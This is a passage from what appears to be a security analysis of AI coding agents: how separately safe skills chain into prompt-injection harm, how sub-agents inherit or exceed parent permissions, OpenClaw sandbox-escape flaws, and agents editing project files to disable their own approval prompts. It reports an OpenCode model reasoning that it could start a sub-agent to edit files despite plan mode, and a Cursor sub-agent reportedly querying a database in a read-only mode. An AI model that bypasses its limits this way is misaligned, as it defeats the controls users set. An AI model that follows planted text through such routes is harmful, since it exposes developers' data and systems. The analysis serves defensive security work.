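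The average also overstates how reliable a single attempt was, because each chain had up to two tries and needed only one success. If the tries were independent and every chain was equally likely to work, a success rate of 79.2% over two tries implies 1 − √0.208, or about 54%, for one. If some chains always worked and the rest never did, the rate for one try would also be 79.2%. The true figure is probably between the two.

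### What single-skill scanners miss

Li and colleagues checked the skills in each of the 612 chains against the results of a scanner from Cisco AI Defense. The scanner had labelled every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and at least one skill unsafe in 522. The other six had missing or incomplete labels. The paper's introduction makes a more sweeping claim, that existing commercial tools for auditing single skills can't identify any of these chains.

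The claim is right in that Cisco's scanner flags individual skills, not chains. A developer who learns that a deployment skill can run commands will probably keep it, since the skill is meant to do that. But a chain needs all its skills, so a developer who refused every flagged skill would have broken at least 522 of the 612 chains without knowing about any of them.

*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of strict policy, which removes every skill that a scanner flags. Without a scanner, the agent assembled the dangerous chain in 63.2% of tests. Removing the flagged skills cut this to between 31.6% and 40.8% across three scanners. The strictest, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, halved the rate but also lowered the agent's score on ordinary work from 0.69 to 0.60. OpenClaw's SkillsGuard cut the rate to 36.8% with no loss on ordinary work.

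Liu, Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the agent kept at least half of its ability to form these chains. Scanners designed for single skills still removed between a third and a half of that ability, with little downside. They are worth using, but approving each skill separately does not show that the skills are safe together.

### How common dangerous pairs are

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many pairs of published skills are dangerous together. They defined eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and ten forbidden combinations of them. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination of capabilities.

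Most of those flags were false alarms. The program that assigned capabilities searched for patterns in text, so a skill could get the network capability just because its documentation mentioned a network. A human reviewer judged a sample of 200 flags. Weighting the results by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flags were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%), which projects to about 4% of all pairs. The estimate rests on that one person's judgment, made after seeing the verdicts of two language models.

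KnotScryer's results imply a far lower figure. Its 13,598 skills form about 92 million pairs, so even if each of the 612 chains were a separate pair, only about seven pairs in a million would form a chain. A developer with 20 randomly chosen skills, which form 190 pairs, would have about eight risky pairs under the 4% estimate. Under KnotScryer's results, roughly one such collection in 800 would contain a working chain.

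Wang and colleagues count pairs of skills that together have what is needed to cause harm, while KnotScryer looks for evidence that data can actually pass from one skill to the other. KnotScryer also limits how many links and candidate chains it keeps, and it ignores skills that communicate through shared files or environment variables, so it must miss some chains, though Li and colleagues don't claim to know how many. Developers install skills that work well together, which probably makes working chains more common than in a random collection.

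Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to count against the idea that harmless skills become dangerous in combination. They asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only the skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair. The explicit request and the models' tendency to comply explained the harm, and the pair didn't add to it.

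But this experiment gave the harmful request directly to the model, so it couldn't show whether one skill's output would lead an agent to another skill. KnotScryer's tests are better evidence on that question. The experiment is still a useful warning about the remedy. Li and colleagues describe an agent that followed a phishing email and sent confidential contract figures to an attacker, but refused after they uninstalled the skill for sending mail. Removing one skill may not remove the danger, because a coding agent with unrestricted shell access often has other ways to send data.

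### Chosen pairs and ordinary requests

The success rates in this research depend heavily on how the researchers chose the skills and worded the request. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Runaway Reaction* with a system called CRIME. It splits a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials, into two complementary abilities and searches 4,000 public skills for a pair that supplies them. The researchers selected 70 pairs for each of eight goals, or 560 in all.

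One version of the request mentions the second skill and gives it a task, such as sending a test message to an outside address. With this wording, unmodified pairs of skills produced the harmful outcome in 27.9% of trials on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini.

In another version, the request is only for ordinary work, such as checking which settings are missing from a configuration file. The chosen pairs caused harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 7.1% for pairs on a related topic and 3.1% for random pairs, so deliberate selection made harm more than five times as likely as random pairing. The 17.0% rate is surprisingly high for a request that gives the agent no reason to use the second skill, and another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

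CRIME can also rewrite the skills. When a pair fails, it makes small edits to the instructions and tries again, keeping only versions that still pass a scanner. After edits to both skills, the success rates with the more helpful request rose to 73.8% and 32.1%. The edits added about 42 tokens on average, and between 92% and 97% of the final skills passed each of three scanners. Because these pairs have been tuned to cause harm, they resemble one malicious skill split in two more than harmless skills that happen to combine badly. An attacker would still have to get both halves installed.

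### Chains that form without causing harm

An agent can run every skill in a dangerous chain without carrying out the harmful act. The CompoSkill study recorded the completed chain and the harmful act separately, so both *a* and *q* can be estimated. It used 380 workplace tasks in six fields, including medicine and system administration. Each chain had a skill that reads something sensitive, a "bridge" skill that repackages it, and a skill that sends, stores or executes the result. The planted instructions described business steps and never named a skill.

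| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: harm done | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: harm done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

The researchers counted harm only when the whole chain had formed, so the harm rate can't exceed the formation rate. The gap between the two depends mostly on the agent platform. Dividing each harm rate by the matching formation rate gives an estimate of *q*, which is between 0.47 and 0.71 on Nanobot, where many of the formed chains caused no harm, and between 0.90 and 0.99 on OpenClaw. OpenClaw agents formed fewer chains but almost always completed the ones they formed, so a defence that relies on the model refusing the last step would have achieved very little there.

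In a further test with DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, chains of three skills were the most harmful. The average rate of harm rose from 35.2% for two skills to 55.4% for three, then fell to 37.8%, 33.6% and 21.8% for four, five and six. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that one intermediate step makes a suspicious transfer look routine, for example by turning stolen settings into an audit report, while each further step gives the agent another chance to lose track of the task. If so, a reviewer with limited time should start with chains of two or three skills.

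### From staged tests to ordinary use

Before a planted instruction can harm someone through a skill chain, that person must have the right skills installed and the agent must read the attacker's text. The chance of harm in an ordinary task is therefore roughly

P(skills installed) × P(agent reads the text) × *a* × *q*.

The tests in KnotScryer and CompoSkill set the first two factors to 1, so their results estimate only *a* × *q*. Suppose a developer has a working chain with a risk of 0.2, but only one task in a thousand brings the agent into contact with planted text. The risk per task falls to 0.0002. Over a thousand tasks, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 18%, which is still far too high for a company with many developers. An attacker can also raise the second factor by planting text where popular skills are likely to read it.

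Some of the tests were also unusually permissive. For example, Wang and colleagues switched off Claude Code's permission checks. In the email case from Li and colleagues, the user asked the agent to handle whatever the messages required, and the attacker knew which skill to name. CompoSkill's results suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know this, but a narrower request would probably have given the agent less reason to send anything.

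The success rates show what can happen when a suitable chain, an attacker's text and a cooperative agent come together. They are good evidence that this class of attack works on real products, but none of these studies measured how many developers it has harmed.

### Guarantees that survive composition

Computer scientists met a similar problem in the 1980s while designing systems that hold both secret and public information. One requirement for such a system is non-interference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on what a public user can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each meet a requirement of this kind, yet the system formed by connecting them can fail it.

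A simpler example shows how programs that are harmless separately can leak a secret together. Suppose one program publishes whether a secret bit matches a random key bit, and a second program supplies the key bit and also publishes it. Neither publication alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

Feedback is a common cause of these failures. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference still holds when systems are connected without feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found a similar pattern for a wider family of security properties, which generally hold when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next, but not when outputs loop back. A coding agent constantly creates feedback, since each skill's result can influence the next call to any skill, including the same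 one.

Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of AI capabilities can each be unable to reach a forbidden outcome but reach it when combined, because some outcomes require two capabilities at once. Spera also shows that a graph of links between single capabilities can't express this requirement without an artificial extra node. Searches that follow one skill's output into the next could therefore miss a harm that needs two separate outputs at the same time.

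These theorems show that a set of skills can be unsafe even when each skill is safe. They don't measure how often skills combine badly, and they apply to precisely specified systems, whereas a marketplace's "clean" label is only the result of a scan.

The same research also found properties that do hold when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about secret information. If every system has it, so does the combination. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) adds that some guarantees can come from the way the parts connect, even if nobody has proved them for the parts. For a coding agent, this is a reason to control which data may pass from one skill to another, as information-flow defences do, as well as inspecting the skills themselves.

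## What a sub-agent receives from its parent

Before changing the function behind the failing test, the developer's agent may start a sub-agent to find every call to it in the codebase. This search only requires reading files. In Claude Code, however, a sub-agent whose definition doesn't list its tools can normally also edit files, run shell commands and use every MCP server connected to the session.

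This sub-agent has far more authority than it needs, but none that its parent lacks. A sub-agent that can do things its parent can't is a worse problem. If a parent that may only read files can start a sub-agent that edits them, the parent can change files through the sub-agent, and its own read-only limit does little to protect them. In the notation used earlier, a sub-agent is one more program *p*, so the parent's effective authority *E* includes everything in *R*(*p*).

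### Choosing a sub-agent and its tools

A sub-agent's definition is a text file with a header and instructions, much like a skill. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude normally picks a sub-agent whose description matches the task. The developer can also ask for one by name, but Claude still writes the task that the sub-agent receives.

Claude Code comes with a sub-agent named Explore, which has read-only tools and would suit the search for callers. It also has a general-purpose sub-agent that could do the same search with much more authority. The developer can block the general-purpose one with a deny rule, but otherwise the model chooses which of the two to use.

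A sub-agent's name doesn't guarantee what it can do. As with skills, a definition in the project's folder replaces a built-in one of the same name, so a repository could replace the read-only Explore agent with a search agent that can run shell commands. The project's definition also takes precedence over one the developer wrote.

The table compares Claude Code's documented defaults as of November 2026 with those in OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* as of September. OpenClaw is a general personal agent that people often use through chat apps. It isn't a dedicated coding tool, but it can run shell commands and start other agents.

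| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools if nobody lists any | The parent conversation's tools, minus a short list | The tools of the parent, or of the agent chosen for the task, minus a short list |
| Tools always removed | Asking the user a question and starting a workflow, among others | Scheduling jobs and sending messages, among others |
| Effect of a tool list | Only the listed tools remain | The list can remove tools but not add any |
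| Parent settings the child can't override | Auto mode, plan mode, accepting edits and bypassing prompts | The sandbox |
| Layers of sub-agents | 3 | 5 |

The short lists of removed tools mostly keep sub-agents from interrupting the user or interfering with the main session. The lists aren't tailored to the sub-agent's task, and both products leave the shell and the file tools available unless somebody removes them.

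In a Claude Code sub-agent, the `tools` field limits which tools are available, whereas a skill's `allowed-tools` only approves tools in advance. The field that removes tools is spelled `disallowed-tools` in skills and `disallowedTools` in sub-agents. Claude Code ignores sub-agent fields it doesn't recognize without reporting an error, so an author who copies the skill's spelling into a sub-agent's header removes no tools. Since version 2.1.296 the debug log has listed unrecognized fields, but few people will look there unless they already suspect a problem. Misspelling a tool name in `tools` is less dangerous, because any tool missing from that list is unavailable, and Claude Code usually refuses to start a sub-agent if no entry matches a tool.

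Anthropic describes several of its example sub-agents as more limited than they are. One is a code reviewer presented as read-only, but it has access to the shell, which can write files. Another is supposed to make read-only database queries, but it also has the shell, and a script checks each command for SQL words that change data. Anthropic prints this script twice, and the second version blocks two words that the first one misses. On macOS and Linux, the check blocks nothing if the developer forgets to make the script executable. A database account without write permission would be a much better safeguard because it doesn't depend on a list of words.

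Giving a sub-agent persistent memory in Claude Code also automatically turns on its tools for reading, writing and editing files, so that it can maintain its notes. Adding memory to a read-only reviewer therefore gives it two tools that change files.

### Inheriting a permission mode

A Claude Code sub-agent runs in its parent's permission mode unless its definition names another. Whether the definition has any effect depends on the parent:

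- If the parent is in auto mode, accepts edits or bypasses all prompts, the sub-agent runs in the same mode and Claude Code ignores the definition.
- If the parent is in plan mode, a read-only mode for preparing changes, the sub-agent stays in plan mode. Members of an "agent team", a separate feature, follow other rules.
- If the parent is in manual mode, or in a mode that refuses any action that would need a prompt, the sub-agent runs in the mode its definition names. It still can't bypass all prompts.

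These rules can stop an author from giving a sub-agent a more cautious mode than its parent's. Sessions start in auto mode by default, so a reviewer defined to run in plan mode will usually run in auto mode. The author has to remove the reviewer's tools instead, which works in every mode.

They also let a sub-agent act with fewer approvals than its parent. A developer may approve each edit in manual mode while a sub-agent from the project's folder makes edits without asking. *E* counts an edit with approval and an edit without it as different actions, so this sub-agent exceeds its parent even though Claude Code is working as documented. Before version 2.1.267, a definition could apparently turn off all prompts for a sub-agent of a manual session. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores the mode field in sub-agents from plugins, but not in those from the project.

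The mode that bypasses approval prompts is the riskiest for a sub-agent to inherit. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may behave less cautiously than the main agent because they have different instructions, and that this mode gives them full access to the system without approval. Deny rules still apply, but a list of pre-approved tools doesn't limit sub-agents because the mode also approves tools that aren't on the list.

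Approvals can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a background sub-agent needs permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session with the sub-agent's name. An answer that lasts for the session also applies to the main conversation, so a developer who means to approve a command for one sub-agent approves it for every agent in the session.

### Accounts, connections and working copies

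A sub-agent often has no account of its own. In Claude Code, a sub-agent whose definition refers to an MCP server that the session already uses shares the parent's connection, so the server will probably treat requests from both agents alike. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) reports that OpenClaw adds the parent's saved logins to those of a new sub-agent as a fallback, so a sub-agent without a login for some service can use its parent's.

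A definition can also connect a sub-agent to a server that isn't available in the main conversation. Anthropic recommends this to keep the server's tool descriptions from taking up space there. The parent can still use the server indirectly, by writing a task that asks the sub-agent to use it. Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code connected to servers defined in a project's sub-agents without checking that the developer trusted the folder. It now checks, and it ignores servers defined in plugin sub-agents.

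Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own copy of the repository, called a worktree. It blocks shell commands that would run in the main copy, and refuses a Bash command if it can't verify that any git operations stay inside the worktree. For PowerShell commands, it checks only where they run. A worktree keeps unfinished edits separate, but it is a poor substitute for a sandbox because it doesn't hide the developer's keys or restrict the network.

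### Context and task text

Most Claude Code sub-agents start with their own instructions, a task message from the parent, the project's standing instructions and a summary of the repository's state, but not the parent's conversation. The Explore sub-agent omits the standing instructions and the repository summary to save time and money. If the standing instructions tell agents to ignore a certain directory, Explore won't receive that instruction unless the task message repeats it.

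A fork is a sub-agent that starts with its parent's whole conversation and exactly the same tools. Claude can start one without being asked, and this has been the default since version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions and since version 2.1.302 elsewhere. Forks are convenient for work that needs a lot of background, but they also receive everything the parent has read, including the text of the issue.

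An ordinary sub-agent may still receive part of that text, because Claude writes the task message from its own context. Delegated text can lose the record of who wrote it, so a sub-agent may mistake a third party's words for its parent's instructions.

In Claude Code, a sub-agent treats messages from its parent as ordinary directions, but no message from an agent counts as the user's approval or changes a sub-agent's permission settings. This safeguard covers only actions that require a permission prompt, so a parent can still direct a sub-agent to take any action it can already take without one.

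More safeguards apply when a sub-agent reports back. Claude Code scans the final report and adds a warning if it imitates Claude Code's messages or mentions settings that turn off prompts. It also labels the report as the sub-agent's words, which carry no authority from the user. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the sub-agent's work before the report reaches Claude. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't determine whether a report is malicious and can't replace limits on what the sub-agent can reach.

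Persistent memory can carry text into later sessions. Each time a sub-agent runs, Claude Code adds the start of its memory file, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, to its instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping this file in the project, where a team can share it. If a sub-agent reads a misleading issue and saves the wrong lesson, that lesson could be in its instructions the next time it runs, possibly on a colleague's computer.

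### How OpenClaw's sub-agents escaped its sandbox

OpenClaw has the best-documented cases of sub-agents failing to inherit their parents' restrictions. In March 2026, its maintainers fixed several flaws that let a sandboxed agent start another agent outside the sandbox.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the earliest of these repairs. An OpenClaw user can set up several agents with different settings. If the setup allowed it, a sandboxed agent could start a child under another agent's settings, and the child ran without a sandbox if those settings had it turned off. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, OpenClaw now blocks a sandboxed agent from starting a child that would run without a sandbox.

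A day after that advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) reported another route out of the sandbox. OpenClaw could start a child in its ordinary sub-agent runtime or in a separate one called ACP, which ran on the host machine. The ordinary runtime checked that the child inherited the sandbox, but ACP had no equivalent check, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25423 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers blocked sandboxed agents from requesting ACP and stopped advertising the option in those agents' instructions.

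The new check covered only the tool that a model uses to start a child. A user could also start ACP directly by typing a chat command, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026) reported on 9 March that this command skipped the check.

OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) describes another ACP flaw from that spring, which let a restricted sub-agent start an ACP child that didn't inherit the limits on nesting depth, number of children, and which agents it could control or start. The fix saves these limits with the child and enforces them there, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41222 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026).

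OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes a related flaw in OpenClaw involving sub-agents with the same parent. A sandboxed sub-agent could stop a sibling or redirect it, and a redirected sibling acted with its own, broader set of tools. OpenClaw checked the request against everything the parent controlled instead of only the caller's own descendants. The sibling became a confused deputy, because the sandboxed sub-agent could use its authority without starting anything new.

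The table gives the severity of these flaws on CVSS, a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | What the sub-agent escaped | Severity | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-32048 | The sandbox, through another agent's settings | 7.7 | 2026.3.1 |
| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | The sandbox, through ACP | 8.0 | 2026.3.2 |
| GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff | The sandbox, through a sibling | 8.8 | 2026.3.11 |
| CVE-2026-44997 | Limits on nesting, children and control | 2.3 | 2026.4.22 |

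These scores are rough. For CVE-2026-32048, OSV lists 7.7, GitLab's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) lists 7.5 and Positive Technologies lists 6.9, which is medium rather than high. For CVE-2026-44997, OSV lists 2.3 and Positive Technologies lists 5.3. Those two assessments differ only on whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target system. None of the scores measures how often anyone has exploited the flaws.

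Each of the sandbox escapes required the attacker to already have some control over the sandboxed agent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a sandbox is meant to contain an agent that somebody has already misled.

The escapes that led to an unsandboxed child happened because OpenClaw offered several ways to start an agent and its developers had enforced the rule on only some of them. Each repair closed the reported route. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation suggests a more general repair, making every route call one function that compares the child's restrictions with the parent's. That function would probably have prevented these escapes, including the one through the chat command.

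By September 2026, OpenClaw had taken some steps in this direction. On every turn, even in resumed sessions, it used a saved record to determine a sub-agent's fixed tool bans, and ordinary tool permissions couldn't override those bans.

Checking permissions doesn't cover everything a parent passes to a child. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) reports that a sandboxed parent could include the real location of the user's workspace in a child's prompt. This is a much smaller problem than losing the sandbox, but comparing the two agents' permissions wouldn't have caught it because the parent passed the location as text.

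### Read-only modes that didn't bind sub-agents

The coding agent OpenCode had a similar gap. In plan mode, its main agent couldn't edit files but could start a sub-agent that could. OpenCode's issue 6527 includes a session from 31 December 2025 in which the model reasoned that plan mode stopped it from making edits, but that it could start sub-agents to make them. The user had pushed the model to reproduce the problem in that session, but had first come across it by accident. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker, because a model trying to finish a task may find the gap itself.

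A later report of the same bug, issue 26514, led to tests that revealed the cause. The tests, in a June 2026 copy of a fork of OpenCode, show that the harness kept separate restrictions for the session and the agent. Plan mode's ban on editing was one of the agent's restrictions. When the agent started a sub-agent, OpenCode passed on only the session's restrictions, which were empty. The sub-agent then used its own defaults, which allowed editing.

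The fork has a function that passes the ban on editing down to sub-agents, and the tests would fail if somebody removed it. It is less clear whether OpenCode's main version has the same repair. OpenCode's *Changelog* had reached version 2.4.2 in November 2026, and its recent headline entries don't mention one, although most releases also include dozens of smaller fixes. Developers should test plan mode with a sub-agent before relying on it, especially since version 2.3.0 made sub-agents run in the background by default.

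A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported the same kind of problem in the forum thread *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*. A sub-agent with a shell had reportedly connected to a database and run requests while the main agent was in a read-only mode. The person who replied agreed that the restriction should apply to sub-agents too and mentioned similar reports. They also asked for more information to reproduce the problem, so the thread is weaker evidence than the OpenCode tests.

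Giving every sub-agent all of its parent's restrictions would break some sensible designs. In another of the OpenCode tests, a controller can't read files, edit them or use the shell. It can only give work to an executor, which may read files and use the shell. If the executor inherited all the controller's restrictions, it could do nothing, so the test requires it to keep its reading and shell access. A separate test requires a ban on the shell to apply to a sub-agent if the ban belongs to the session.

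Harness designers thus have to distinguish limits the user set for the whole session from limits that only define one agent's job. The controller has no shell because running commands is the executor's job, and it can still ask the executor to run them. The user chooses plan mode to stop all agents from making edits. OpenCode's bug came from storing that choice as if it applied to only one agent. Attenuation, the rule that sub-agents may have less authority than their parents but never more, also has to specify whose authority sets the upper limit.

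### More authority than the task needs

None of these repairs would change the sub-agent that is looking for callers, since it has no more authority than its parent. Its excess is the subject of *When Child Inherits*. Cai and colleagues model a group of agents as a tree, with the user's main agent at the top, and state three conditions that should always hold. For a sub-agent *b* with parent *a*, these are:

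- **Resources.** Access(*b*) ⊆ *τ*(*ρ*(*b*)), where *ρ*(*b*) is the sub-agent's role and *τ* gives the tools and services that the role may use.
- **Memory.** If *b* should inherit all of its parent's memory, then *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*). If the parent selects part of it, *b* gets no more than that part, and otherwise *b* gets none.
- **Termination.** An agent may stop *b* only if it has the right to stop agents and is either *b*'s parent or the main agent.

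The condition on resources excludes abilities that a comparison with the parent would allow. Suppose the parent can read, edit, use the shell and reach the network, and the search for callers needs only reading. A sub-agent with all four abilities has no more than its parent, but it violates the condition because the search doesn't need the other three.

The condition specifies what a harness should enforce once the roles are right, but a developer still has to write *τ*. This is fairly easy for a role such as "find callers of a function" and much harder for "debug this", where the work may need almost anything. The sub-agent gets more access than it needs if the role is too broad, and has to stop and ask if it is too narrow. Cai and colleagues propose a central registry that would record each sub-agent's permitted tools and check every call against them.

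The researchers tested OpenClaw version 3.13, apparently the release numbered 2026.3.13, with mostly default settings and command-line access turned on. Sub-agents in that version received every tool except four for managing sessions. In one test, they started a sub-agent for an unrelated purpose, then told it to run a disguised program and make the program start at each login. The sub-agent did both, and OpenClaw neither asked for approval nor blocked anything.

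The researchers gave these instructions directly to the sub-agent, so the test doesn't measure how often a planted message would succeed. It does show that the harness didn't match the sub-agent's tools to its job. Turning on command-line access for the main agent also gave it to the sub-agent, which had no use for it.

In another test, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped a sibling that was tracking the price, simply because the researchers told it to. This is surprising because OpenClaw had restricted control over siblings in version 2026.3.11. The paper attributes the result to the model's reasoning and not to a specific tool call. But a model can't stop another process by reasoning alone, so some tool must have carried out the request. It could have been the shell, since command-line access was turned on. If so, the fix restricted the official way to control siblings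 but left the shell as another way to do it.

Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with five more models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and report that all five reproduced the core failures. They conclude that switching models wouldn't fix the problem. This is convincing for the missing checks, because OpenClaw lacks them whatever model it runs. But the paper doesn't give success rates, and in the experiments on skill chains, models differed widely in how often they took a harmful step. A better model could make such failures less frequent even if the harness still allowed them.

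The researchers also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Neither has long-running sub-agents that users can talk to, as OpenClaw does, so the test in which one sub-agent stopped another didn't apply. Both also start sub-agents with narrower instructions, but neither formally matches tools to roles. Hermes asks for confirmation when a command contains certain keywords, which helps but leaves the decision to the user. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to these frameworks having fewer features, and expect similar problems if the frameworks add more without a proper system of authorization.

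### How copied context spreads and goes stale

In the memory test, Cai and colleagues gave OpenClaw's main agent a harmless instruction to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the sub-agent about the file, but it read the file out when the researchers sent it a message containing "popcorn".

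The sub-agent clearly received a rule that had nothing to do with its job, but it is less certain how. According to the paper, OpenClaw copies the parent's complete working state, including the chat history, and the model chooses whether to keep information in the chat or save it to a file. The rule might therefore have reached the sub-agent through a shared file. This matters for the repair, because a harness that stopped copying the chat would still pass on anything in shared files.

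The researchers changed the file's contents after starting the sub-agent, which then read out the new version. They take this as evidence that inheritance is "live". The simpler explanation is that the sub-agent inherited an old rule and opened a file that had since changed.

If every new sub-agent gets a full copy of its parent's context, a planted instruction in the main agent's context will reach all of its descendants. Suppose each agent starts four sub-agents, down to a third layer. There are then 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants, and all of them receive the instruction. If instead each parent writes a short task message, and a contaminated parent passes the instruction on with probability *p*, the expected number of contaminated descendants is

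4*p* + (4*p*)² + (4*p*)³.

For *p* = 0.3 this is about 4.4. The value of *p* is only an illustration, and an attacker would try to write text that parents are likely to repeat. Even so, starting sub-agents with a short message makes a large difference. Claude Code's ordinary sub-agents start this way. A fork copies the whole conversation, but it can't start another fork.

An agent that receives an instruction may not follow it, but each additional copy makes it more likely that the instruction reaches an agent that will, possibly one with tools the others lack.

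A sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's memory can also miss later corrections. If the developer notices a planted instruction and removes it from the parent, a sub-agent that copied it earlier still has it. Likewise, if a developer tells the agent to test against one database and later changes their mind, a sub-agent that is already running may keep using the first one. Giving each sub-agent less of the parent's memory doesn't solve this, because even that smaller share can become out of date.

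Cai and colleagues derive this failure from the way the frameworks work, but their experiment tests something slightly different. The main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result. Meanwhile, a sub-agent changed the file to "COMPROMISED", but the main agent's approval stayed on record. This is an ordinary race condition between two programs that use the same file. It shows that agents can act on outdated information, but not that a sub-agent will follow an instruction its parent has already withdrawn.

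In Claude Code, if a sub-agent has the wrong instructions, Claude can send it corrections, and the developer can open its transcript and write to it directly, but one of them has to think of doing so. Condensing the main conversation doesn't change the sub-agents' transcripts, and a sub-agent that Claude resumes keeps its full history, so an old instruction can return after it is gone from the main agent's context. A deny rule in the settings is more dependable than a correction in the conversation because it applies to sub-agents as well as the main agent.

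A sub-agent's permissions can also become outdated. In a passage on permission to publish to GitHub, OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* explains that existing sub-agents keep the policy on record for them. If the user corrects a policy that wrongly ruled out publishing, the correction applies only to new sub-agents. This delay is the safer kind, because it leaves existing sub-agents with too little authority. If any recorded permission behaved the same way after a user tightened it, a running sub-agent would keep authority the user meant to remove.

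Cai and colleagues propose two repairs for memory but don't report testing either. In one, the harness divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and gives a sub-agent only those its role is allowed to see. The joke-teller would then never receive the rule about the file. This works only if the information is labelled correctly when the agent saves it, a problem they leave to future work. Text from a public issue would be especially hard to label, because the sub-agent fixing the bug needs to read it.

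The other repair is a shared log of changes. When the parent updates or withdraws a segment, the harness adds a permanent entry. Before acting on a segment, a sub-agent checks the log to see whether the parent has withdrawn it since *t*₀. A model might ignore the result, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the harness runs the check and rejects work based on outdated information.

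The log identifies segments, but agents constantly rewrite what they read. If a sub-agent has already turned a planted instruction into its own plan, withdrawing the original segment won't remove the plan unless the harness also recorded where the plan came from.

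## Code-editor flaws that let an agent change its own settings

In 2025, several code editors kept some of their harness's rules in the project folder, where the agent could edit them. An agent that can rewrite these rules can give itself any authority they can grant, so its effective authority *E* is larger than what its current settings grant.

Keeping settings files in a project gives everyone who works on it the same tests, formatting and tools without manual setup. Before agents, though, a person usually wrote those files.

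### How an edit becomes permission to run a program

The flaws in this section share three conditions. Text from someone else, such as the issue about the failing test, influences the agent. The agent is allowed to write files in the project without asking, because editing files is its job. At least one of those files controls the agent or the editor, for instance by turning off approval prompts or naming a program to start. An agent that only has permission to edit text can therefore cause the editor to run a program.

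The editor is another confused deputy because it acts with the developer's authority on a file that doesn't record whether the developer or the agent wrote it.

The formula for *E* given earlier counts the programs an agent can call. Here the agent writes a file, which the editor reads later, perhaps in another session. The agent never calls the editor, so the formula must also count every program that acts on a file the agent can write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the company Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), similarly describes an agent's reach as including "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

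The table sorts six flaws from 2025 by the missing check and gives their CVSS severity.

| Missing check | Flaw and product | Published | Severity | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before the agent turns off its own prompts | CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot | 12 August | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 |
| Approval to create a tool-server file | CVE-2025-54135, Cursor | 5 August | 8.6 | 1.3.9 |
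| New approval after a tool server changes | CVE-2025-54136, Cursor | 1 August | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Path comparison that ignores capital letters | CVE-2025-59944, Cursor | 3 October | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Approval to create an editor settings file | CVE-2025-54130, Cursor | 5 August | 7.5 | 1.3.9 |
| Confirmation before the editor fetches an address named in a file | CVE-2025-49150, Cursor | 11 June | 5.9 | 0.51.0 |

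### An approval setting within the agent's reach

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the simplest case. Rehberger was using Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Copilot saved its edits to disk immediately, without asking. VS Code also had an experimental setting that turned off all of Copilot's confirmations, and it accepted this setting from a file in the project. Copilot could therefore edit that file to turn off its own confirmations, and the change took effect at once.

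Rehberger showed that text planted in a source file could lead Copilot to change the setting and then start a program, on both Windows and macOS. Invisible text was much less reliable, and models often refused to follow it. When Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, Microsoft was already tracking it. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had also found it, so it was probably not hard to find.

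The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger tested VS Code, which is a different product. A company that checks its software against the CVE catalogue could easily overlook VS Code.

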